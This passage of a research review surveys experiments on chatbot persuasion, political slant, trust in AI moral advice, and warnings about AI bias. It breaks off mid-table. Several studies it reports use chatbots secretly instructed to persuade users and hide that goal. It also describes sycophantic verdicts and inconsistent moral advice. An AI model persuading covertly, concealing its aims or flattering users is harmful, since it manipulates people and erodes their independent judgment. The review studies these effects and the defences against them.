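Few experiments check whether such shifts last. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a side experiment that did, with 2,922 people. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found for a favourable writing assistant on the same subject.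 Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10, about 60% of the original effect. Potter and colleagues cite a longer-lasting case, in which GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months. But that chatbot gave each person evidence against a specific claim, and a vaguer liking for social media may fade faster.

### Who is most easily moved

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report on the Talk2AI project, which followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations. They assigned each person one of four models and one topic: climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each ten-turn conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they held their original position and how much the conversation had changed their views.

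Participants who reported more change in their opinions tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. They also scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard. People who enjoy weighing arguments have more opportunity to find one convincing. Most participants stayed close to their original level of conviction from week to week, even when they reported some change of opinion.

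The title overstates the findings. Participants reported how much they felt influenced, which people can overestimate or underestimate. There was no comparison group without the chatbot, so the experiment shows only that agreeable people reported more influence, not that they were persuaded more. Agreeable people may also be more willing to tell a researcher that the conversation had an effect. The measured traits and features of the conversations together accounted for only about a third of the variation in reported change, too little to sort people into the persuadable and the immune.

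Experiments that measured opinions themselves are less consistent about who is easier to persuade. Potter and colleagues found that people who were more excited than worried about AI moved 2.6 points toward Biden, while the others moved only 1 point. This fits the finding about trust. But Goel's participants who thought highly of AI's objectivity and knowledge were not detectably easier to persuade. Aldahoul and colleagues found no difference by news consumption, interest in politics or familiarity with language models, but people moved less when the model argued against their own party. The common assumption that chatbots mainly sway the uninformed therefore has little support so far.

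### From one conversation to an electorate

A slanted chatbot that moves each user by a point or two could swing elections if hundreds of millions of people use it, but this assumes that people have political conversations with chatbots without being paid to, that the shifts last, and that paid study participants react as other people do. It also assumes that other sources don't undo the effect and that the slant favors the same side for most users.

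The most serious gap in these experiments is that almost all of them forced exposure by having the researchers choose the subject and require a minimum number of messages. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot to see what happens without these requirements. For four weeks, 3,160 registered voters from three states used it for everyday tasks. Then, for eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject in passing, at most once per conversation, and only where it fit.

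The subject often didn't fit the conversation, and after five weeks only a third of these users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, and by the end the share was 60%. These users' opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the first group shifted by 1 percentage point and the second by 21.

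Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because persuasive conversations rarely arise by themselves. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the reason. If the slant had no effect on the 40% who never encountered it, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06, which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks about basic income, even two or three of them, evidently have a much weaker effect than a sustained argument.

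The field experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to promote one policy by slipping it into conversations about other things. It is weaker evidence about a default slant, which appears whenever a user asks a political question. The side experiment on social media is closer to that case because participants had to discuss the subject, and there the hidden slant had five times the effect. The influence of a default slant therefore depends heavily on how often people ask political questions. In Pew's survey, 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms.

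The delay before measurement also matters, because a shift has to last until election day to affect a vote. If an effect shrank by 40% in three weeks, a conversation in August would matter fairly little by November unless the user kept having similar ones. Repeated conversations could in principle build up an effect, but weekly surveys in the field experiment showed no detectable shift in any of the seven weeks they covered and no clear upward trend.

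Slanted conversations may affect paid participants more or less than ordinary users. Paid participants have a reason to read carefully, and the rules often kept them talking, while ordinary users may skim the answers. But ordinary users choose questions they care about and ask a chatbot they know. Trust in the purpose-built chatbot rose only slightly during its first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, so a month of familiarity probably doesn't change much, though years of it might.

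Competing sources should weaken most effects. Participants in a laboratory-style experiment give their opinions before hearing any reply to the chatbot, whereas voters also hear from relatives, newspapers and both campaigns. The field experiment allowed for this because participants continued their normal lives for eight weeks. But few people will ever hear a rival account of the Lacey Act, so a slant probably has its most lasting effect on subjects like that, where the chatbot's explanation may be the only one a person reads.

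Small effects could still be important if many users encounter the same slant. The effects of newspapers that lean in different directions partly cancel out in the national average, but the effects of chatbots that all lean the same way do not. Aldahoul and colleagues found that every model they compared with voters gave survey answers that placed it on the Democratic side. Sycophancy works against a shared slant because it pushes users toward whatever they already believe.

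By a rough estimate, slanted chatbot answers would decide only a very close election. In a state with five million voters, the 8% who ask chatbots how to vote would be 400,000 people. If chatbots cause 2% of them to switch parties, which is about what the uncontrolled change in Biden's lead would imply, 8,000 votes change sides and the margin moves by 16,000 votes, or 0.3 points. If the newer result on default models is right, the true figure is smaller and may be zero. The effect would be about six times as large if half the electorate asked chatbots how to vote, and it could be larger still if a company deliberately told its model to argue for one side. Deliberate slant seems more worrying than today's default slant, although users would be more likely to notice it.

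### When a change of mind is a harm

People also change their minds for good reasons. A voter who opposes a tax after learning from a chatbot how it works is better informed. So even a large shift in attitude isn't evidence of harm by itself.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to tell good influence from bad without first agreeing on the right political answer. Its standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Researchers record participants' opinions before and after. If chatbots shift people's opinions in the same directions as these polls do, the paper counts that as evidence that their influence is good.

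The researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss topics from four earlier deliberative polls with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. They instructed the models to be discussion partners without taking a side. Of the participants who discussed American politics, 44% said their views had changed. The average changes on the 65 policy proposals correlated with those in the original polls, but not among participants who chatted about travel instead. The six models had very similar effects.

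This can be consistent with the finding that uninstructed models have no detectable effect, because Aldahoul and colleagues looked only for movement toward the side a model had taken in a survey, while Hewitt and colleagues looked for movement in any direction. People can learn things from a chatbot that change their minds without all moving toward its slant.

Deliberation in the polls also brought participants' views closer together, but conversations with a chatbot did not, and may have pushed them slightly further apart. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the reason is sycophancy, with chatbots more inclined than other citizens to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

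Deliberative polls are an imperfect standard, because somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. A chatbot might also lead people to the same conclusion as a poll would but by worse means, or to a different one because it had better information. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate, especially if the chatbot's maker would profit from it. Basic income is a plausible example. Velez and colleagues chose it partly because AI companies have an interest in policies that might soften the social effects of their products.

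Hewitt and colleagues also list what makes influence objectionable: it may tilt political competition unfairly, lead people away from the truth, or bypass their judgment through deception. The trade-off that Hackenburg and colleagues found between persuasiveness and accuracy is a clear warning about the second of these. But a slanted answer with no false statements can still be harmful if the user mistakes a selection of the arguments for the whole case.

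A reader might learn about wrongful convictions from the It-depends answer and turn against the death penalty. The reader has learned something true and relevant, but the answer left out the argument that some murderers deserve to die. If that argument would have changed the reader's conclusion, the omission is partly responsible for the shift. Researchers could measure its effect by giving one group the slanted answer and another group the same facts along with the missing argument. If both groups end up with the same opinions, the slant has done little harm on that question. Any difference between the groups is the part of the shift caused by the omission.

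## Trust and over-reliance on questions of value

How much a slanted answer changes people's views depends partly on how much they trust a chatbot on questions that facts can't settle.

### Over-reliance without an answer key

Trust is an attitude. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well. Reliance is behaviour, and a person relies on a chatbot when its answer affects their judgements or actions. People can rely on a source they don't trust, for example because they have no other. Over-reliance means giving a chatbot's answer more weight than the reasons for it justify.

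On factual tasks, researchers can detect over-reliance by having a chatbot give wrong answers and counting how many people follow them. In a study by He and colleagues, participants over-relied in this sense when they stopped believing a true headline because a chatbot had called it false. Researchers can't run the same test on whether the death penalty is justified, because that question has no agreed answer. Counting how often people side with the chatbot doesn't reveal over-reliance either, because people can accept or reject its view with or without careful thought.

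Researchers can look instead at how people reached their judgment. Three signs point to over-reliance even when nobody knows the right answer:

- People follow inconsistent advice. If a chatbot recommends abolition to one user and execution to another who asked the same question, and both users agree with it, chance has largely decided what they think.
- People underestimate the effect of the advice. Someone who doesn't realise that a chatbot has moved them can't ask whether it should have.
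- People act on the advice and later disown the choice, saying that it wasn't really theirs.

None of these signs proves over-reliance. A person may follow inconsistent advice because it came with a good argument, forget what first persuaded them of a sound view, or disown a choice only because it turned out badly.

### How much people say they trust chatbots

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Each participant rated six sources of information on two of six topics, from "not at all" trusted to "very much". The table shows the results for chatbots:

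| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

About 670 people rated each topic, so the margin of error is almost four points. The gap between health and elections could be due to chance, but the drop for relationships is far too large to be.

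On most topics, chatbots ranked fourth of the six sources. More people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family, while fewer trusted either social media or newspapers and television. The exception was climate change, on which more people trusted chatbots than friends and family. Even on relationships, more people trusted a web search than a chatbot. But the two are hard to separate, because search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results.

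Enock and Margetts studied whether people trust chatbots to give accurate information. A person may trust a chatbot to say when the polls close and what each candidate has promised, but still not want its opinion on how to vote. The survey therefore can't show that 63% of people trust chatbots on contested political questions. People trusted chatbots least on relationships, the topic where they were most likely to be thinking of advice.

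These figures probably overstate trust among the British public. In the sample, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC in 2026. Regular users had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots, depending on the topic. Right-leaning participants were slightly more likely than others to trust them on elections, which contrasts with the American evidence on slant, where Republicans saw more bias than Democrats.

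Stated trust is also a poor guide to what people do. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% turned to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, such as help with an important decision. Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose a source they trust enough and can reach immediately over one they trust more. A friend may be asleep, and a therapist costs money. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a chatbot's advice after one 20-minute session, even on decisions hard to reverse. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had brought no measurable gain in well-being.

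### Perceived bias and trust in emotional support

Amat-Lefort and colleagues also tested whether people who see a chatbot as biased trust it less. They surveyed 1,343 people in the United States and six European countries who used chatbots for emotional support. To measure perceived bias, the researchers asked, among other things, whether the chatbot made prejudiced assumptions about users' culture, gender or sexual orientation, and whether it pushed a single view of well-being. They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates the relationships among several survey measures at once.

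Among people with similar views of a chatbot's privacy, personalisation and humanlike manner, those who perceived one standard deviation more bias reported 0.11 standard deviations less trust. The link between views of privacy and trust was over four times as strong (0.49). Perceived bias was more strongly linked to how much benefit people saw in using a chatbot (−0.30) than to trust.

The weak link between perceived bias and trust may understate how much bias matters. Before the adjustment for other opinions, the two overlapped heavily, at 0.72 on an index where 1 means they are indistinguishable. People who saw bias evidently tended to dislike other things about the chatbot too. The survey also covered only current users, so it left out anyone who had given up on chatbots because of bias. On the other hand, people answered all the questions at once, so some may have called a chatbot biased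 because they already distrusted it.

Perceived bias was significantly linked to trust only in Italy and Spain. Among people aged 45 or over, and among those without a degree, perceived benefits significantly predicted how often they used chatbots for support, but trust did not. These users might consult a chatbot about as often even if they lost trust in it.

### Rating a chatbot as a moral adviser

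People tend to think well of a chatbot's moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without knowing which were which. GPT-4's were rated better on almost every measure. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, reports that university undergraduates wrote the human evaluations and attributes the result to how the two sets were written.

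Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and saw no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

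Marcus has a point, because readers who can't solve a dilemma themselves can judge the advice by little except how convincing it sounds. Giving the model an example of the columnist's writing to imitate can reduce the influence of style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) describes a pilot study that did this with 20 of Appiah's columns. According to its title, trust also depends on whether people are told that the advice came from an AI.

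Myers and Everett (2025) found that people rate human moral advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones even when the advice is identical. One possible reason, given in the paper's title, is that people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian advisers. Utilitarians judge an act by its total effect on everyone's well-being, so they will often accept killing one person to save five. Many people would not want an adviser to reason that way about their own family.

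People may admire a piece of moral advice and still distrust the machine that wrote it. Whether they follow the advice is a separate question, which researchers have tested using a dilemma on which utilitarians and their critics disagree.

### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger.

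Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked for their own judgment. Some participants knew ChatGPT had written the answer, while others thought it came from a moral adviser.

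Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced participants' judgments on both versions of the trolley dilemma. Disclosing ChatGPT as the source made no significant difference. In the bridge version, 63% of participants thought it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT recommended the sacrifice, compared with 25% when it advised against it.

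That 38-point gap probably overstates the advice's influence on a typical reader. The researchers analysed only the 767 people who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was, a restriction they had planned in advance. People who forgot the advice that quickly are unlikely to have been strongly moved by it.

Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. As with the users of writing assistants, most of them could be right. If ChatGPT's advice raised approval by 19 points in one group and lowered it by 19 in the other, it may have changed the minds of only 19% of participants, which is close to the 20% who said they would have judged differently without it.

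Better evidence comes from the judgments people said they would have made without advice. If those who changed their minds had known it, these imagined judgments would have been the same whichever advice they had read. But people who had read advice in favour of the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. Participants also thought others were more influenced than they were themselves, estimating that only 67% of the other participants would have judged the same without advice.

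### Advice without reasons

A defender of these participants could say that they did nothing wrong. They read an argument, found it persuasive and updated their view, and they couldn't have known that ChatGPT had argued the opposite elsewhere. The 2025 paper reports an experiment that tests this defence. In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues repeated the bridge dilemma with 1,269 people, but deleted the argument from half of the answers and left only the recommendation. The table shows how many participants thought it right to push the stranger:

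| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument made no significant difference. This is the clearest sign of over-reliance in these experiments, because a recommendation without an argument gives a reader almost no reason to change their mind when it could have gone either way. The participants can't be blamed for not knowing that it could have, but over-reliance depends on how good the advice was, whether or not they could tell.

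Stated trust did not predict influence in this study either. Participants rated ChatGPT lower than the moral adviser on moral authority (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6), but its advice influenced them about as much. They also found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but were no more likely to follow the advice.

Krügel and colleagues think that people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a painful choice, and find reasons for doing so afterwards. Their evidence is that people who followed advice from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than people who followed identical advice from the moral adviser did. The researchers argue that participants couldn't appeal to ChatGPT's authority, so they credited its reasoning instead. But people may have expected less of a chatbot in 2023 and been pleasantly surprised. The experiment also posed an imaginary dilemma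 in a five-minute survey that paid $1.25, which gave participants little reason to think for themselves.

According to the 2025 paper, ChatGPT soon learned to recognise the trolley problem and stopped taking sides on it. But chatbots can still give inconsistent moral advice. The newer model in Naveed and Fain's tests sometimes cleared both parties to the same dispute of blame.

### A replication in Japan

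Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the experiment with 1,814 Japanese participants and compared them with 111 people who received no advice. In the switch version, people without advice split almost evenly, and recommendations from both ChatGPT and a supposed expert shifted judgments. In the bridge version, 22.5% of people without advice approved of pushing the stranger, and neither source's recommendations had a detectable effect.

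The bridge result conflicts with both American experiments. Krügel and colleagues directly compared advice to push with advice not to push, and found a large gap that did not appear in Japan. This rules out Ikeda's suggestion that the result came to light only because of the control group. The difference may be cultural, as Ikeda also suggests, or it may come from the advice itself, which GPT-4 wrote afresh for the Japanese experiment. Until someone separates these explanations, it is unsafe to assume that a chatbot can reverse a firm moral intuition outside the United States.

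Ikeda also asked people to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, only 21.6% chose the man. Advice to choose him raised that share, while advice to choose the woman changed little. Ikeda takes this to suggest that chatbots can reinforce stereotypes more easily than weaken them. A simpler explanation is that most people already chose the woman without advice, so advice in her favour could change few answers.

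Participants who often doubt their own decisions were more likely to say that AI advice had changed their answer. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of such doubt raised the odds by about 35%, and the pattern was similar for advice from experts. Participants with more trust in AI were not detectably more likely to say that its advice had changed their answer. This analysis counted only changes that people reported, so it would have missed anyone who was swayed without realising it.

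### Picking up a bias from an algorithm

A user may ask a chatbot hundreds of questions, and the slant of its earlier answers could affect how they approach the next question before the chatbot answers it. Glickman and Sharot (2024) show in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that people can absorb a bias this way, though their evidence comes mostly from tasks far removed from moral questions.

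In one task, participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first group of participants called 53% of all sets sad. An image-recognition program trained on their answers exaggerated this error and called 65% sad. Fifty new participants then gave their own answer on each set before seeing the program's. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 50% before they saw any of the program's answers to 61% in the last of six rounds. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

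Labeling the source as an AI or a person made more difference in this experiment than in most of the experiments on persuasion. When the program disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI, but only 17% if they thought it was a person. People have good reason to think a machine is better than they are at averaging 12 faces in half a second, but less reason to think it is better at judging the ethics of the death penalty.

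Glickman and Sharot tested awareness with a different task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Three algorithms gave estimates after each trial: one was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors. Participants' own estimates became more accurate with the correct algorithm and about two points too high with the biased one. These effects were equally large relative to how much people's scores varied, but participants reported that the correct algorithm had influenced them more. They may have noticed an influence mainly when it seemed to help them.

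The experiment closest to a question of values used pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. After viewing them, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. The choices of people who viewed abstract patterns instead did not change significantly. Participants were still answering a factual question, since statistics can show who is most likely to hold a job. Nobody in these experiments had a conviction to defend, so bias probably spreads more easily there than it would on an issue like the death penalty.

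### Moral judgments in real conversations

All of these participants received advice that researchers had chosen for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked instead at about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify and summarise the conversations.

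Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment distorted when it isn't authentic to the person's own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows the forest matters ecologically, but a chatbot pressures them into thinking that economic needs should come first. Pressure in the other direction would be just as bad, because the standard is what the person cares about, not which side is right.

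Transcripts rarely reveal a user's values, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion, meaning how far users relied on Claude for moral judgments. In mild cases, users occasionally ask for its opinion on a question of values. In moderate cases, they regularly rely on it to judge right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they are a good person. In severe cases, they systematically leave moral judgment to it and might write that they trust only its ethical guidance. According to Anthropic, about one conversation in 70 was mild, one in 210 moderate and one in 2,100 severe.

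These rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for work. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moral questions seldom arise. Sharma and colleagues also measured the potential for distorted beliefs and for actions that conflict with a person's values. About 8% to 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, as did 5% to 6% of those about society and culture.

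The boundaries between levels are also uncertain. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, and a single level separates asking for an occasional opinion from using a chatbot as a regular moral judge.

In the moderate and severe cases, users almost always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed it. Claude most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner manipulative or toxic. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to another's judgment isn't harmful in itself. A person who wants a second opinion on a quarrel may get a good one. But Claude had heard only one side of these quarrels, so a confident verdict on the absent person was often less reliable than it sounded.

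### Choices that users disowned

Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to disown them, writing things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs of such distorted actions in 0.018% of the conversations, or about 270, but no cases in which a value judgment had demonstrably become distorted.

That absence is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. People who don't notice that their values have shifted have no reason to regret it. Regret can also reflect a bad outcome rather than a distorted judgment. Someone whose message ended a relationship may say that the message didn't sound like them, but might have been proud of the same words if the partner had apologised.

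Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorted values got a larger share of thumbs up than average, which fits the evidence that sycophancy makes people trust a chatbot more. When there were signs that a user's values or actions had become distorted, the share was below average. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, so low ratings were to be expected, though Anthropic presents the difference as a reversal in how users see such conversations.

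High ratings could become a problem if companies train chatbots to earn them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, on 360 made-up conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make Claude much more or less likely to take over.

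## Whether warnings about bias protect users

In the experiment with chatbots that had a hidden liberal or conservative slant, people who noticed the slant shifted about as much as those who didn't. Telling people beforehand that the source may be biased or may try to persuade them, known as forewarning, might offer more protection. Its effect is also easier to measure, because researchers can randomly choose who gets the warning.

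Experiments have tested messages that make quite different claims:

- An AI wrote this.
- AI systems can be biased.
- This AI is biased against your side.
- Somebody has told this AI to persuade you.

Readers who learn that an AI had instructions to argue for abolishing the death penalty have good reason to wonder what its case left out, whereas learning only that an AI wrote the case gives them no particular reason to think it one-sided.

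The usual account of why forewarning might work is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people who recognise an attempt to persuade them draw on what they know about persuasion, for instance by looking for flaws in the argument. A shopper who learns that a sales assistant earns commission on one brand of television will listen differently to praise of that brand, but a sign announcing the commission adds nothing if the shopper already knew about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI labels, which may fail because they tell people what they already know.

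### Labels that identify an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label on 1,500 British adults. A chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra argued for one of 60 policies, with hidden instructions to persuade through facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. Some participants saw no label, while others saw a notice for at least ten seconds before the conversation and a banner throughout it.

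Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points would be practically negligible, and the results ruled out a larger one. Participants noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But they didn't need it, because even in the group without a label, at least 98% said they had talked to an AI chatbot. In that group, 29.5% falsely remembered having seen a label.

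An earlier experiment suggests that labelling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive, even when most readers would not otherwise have thought an AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. When they named no author, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0).

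This result may not hold for a plainer label. The word "expert" may have made the AI seem authoritative while the label made people warier, so that the effects cancelled out. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. They also collected their data in 2024, when people had less experience with chatbots.

In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images did reduce belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because a picture is evidence only if a camera recorded a real event, whereas an argument for paying student athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it.

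### Disclosing an intent to persuade

A third group in the British experiment saw the same AI label. They also read which position the chatbot would argue for, that it had instructions to change their opinion, and that it was not supposed to admit this during the conversation. They could read the instructions themselves. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

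Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same chatbot for everyone, and it had no information about who had seen which label, so the extra disclosure must have caused the difference. It is unclear which part of the disclosure did. Learning that a chatbot is designed to change their minds may be enough to make users wary, or they may object more to learning that it has been instructed to hide this.

People may not need to know a particular chatbot's instructions for a warning to protect them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a more general warning on 3,208 Americans. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning did not describe how the chatbot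 in the experiment would behave.

In the first of two experiments, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 issues, including the death penalty for murder, with Grok 4.5. The chatbots argued against each participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. In the second experiment, some participants read a general warning, and others read a version that also named the direction in which the chatbot would try to move them. The general warning reduced the change in participants' opinions by 3.2 points out of 100, and the version that named the direction reduced it by 3.5. The difference between the two was far from significant (p = 0.86). However, each estimate has a margin of error of more than three points, so naming the direction could still help somewhat.

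Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. This estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It averages the percentage reductions for different topics and styles of argument. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The two methods weight the results differently, and neither is obviously right. Some of the 8.4 points may also not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. The warnings clearly worked, but it is hard to say whether they removed a quarter of the chatbots' influence, half of it or more.

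A school or an election authority could give a general warning about bias without the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions protects people only if the operator is honest about them, and an organisation that secretly instructs a chatbot to manipulate voters is unlikely to be. But a general warning would make people just as suspicious of honest chatbots.

### Accusing a chatbot of partisan bias

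Politicians already warn people about AI bias. Donald Trump has often called AI "woke", and DiGiuseppe and Robison studied whether such attacks make chatbots less persuasive. Each of their 2,144 participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

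Before the conversation, one group read nothing about bias and another read a general note about it. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party opposing their own. A fourth read a similar warning with added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

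Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who read no warning. It fell by 0.93 points among those who read the warning about training data and by 0.86 among those who read the stronger warning, which included Altman. The warnings thus reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, with a confidence interval of 16% to 40% for the larger reduction. The share of people who completely reversed a strongly held belief fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the stronger one.

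The general note made no measurable difference. According to the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), it changed the result by only 0.03 points on the same scale. The note's wording may explain why it had much less effect than Orchinik and Rand's general warning. Participants read that no system is perfectly neutral, but also that ChatGPT's training data represented many viewpoints and that companies work to reduce bias. Much of this is reassuring, and the note didn't mention manipulation. But nobody has compared the two texts in the same experiment, and the chatbots' tasks also differed.

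### Arguing back

DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined how the warnings changed the conversations. People who distrust a chatbot might stop making an effort, dismiss what it tells them, or argue with it. The researchers measured effort by counting the words each participant wrote. For argumentativeness, they had an AI model compare two conversations at a time and pick the one in which the human had argued more. Each of the 2,010 conversations they analysed appeared in about 60 comparisons.

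They turned these decisions into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like the rating system in chess. If two conversations have scores a and b, and we ignore ties, the probability that the judge picks the first as more argumentative is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the first conversation is one point ahead. The model finds the scores that best fit all the decisions, so the researchers can compare conversations that the judge never saw side by side.

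People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. They did not seem more dismissive, although few participants were dismissive, which makes that measure less reliable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found similar results. Participants who knew about the chatbot's instructions reported looking for flaws and thinking of counterarguments more often than those who saw only the AI label. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label (an average of 3.4 versus 3.0), and they were not significantly angrier than those who saw only the label.

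These results fit the persuasion knowledge model, but they don't prove that arguing back protected people. Someone who finds a chatbot unconvincing for another reason will also argue with it more. Both experiments also required a minimum number of messages, so participants could not leave early. Outside an experiment, some people who read the warning might close the window and miss the sound arguments as well as the misleading ones.

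### Why warnings failed with a writing assistant

In the 2026 experiment in which people wrote essays with a slanted AI assistant, telling them about the bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Dolan reports that this was true whether they were told before writing or immediately afterwards. The team had expected the warning to work because similar interventions have helped people resist misinformation.

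The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Message | Task | What the AI did | Effect of the message on attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI wrote this | Reading | Argued for a policy | None detected |
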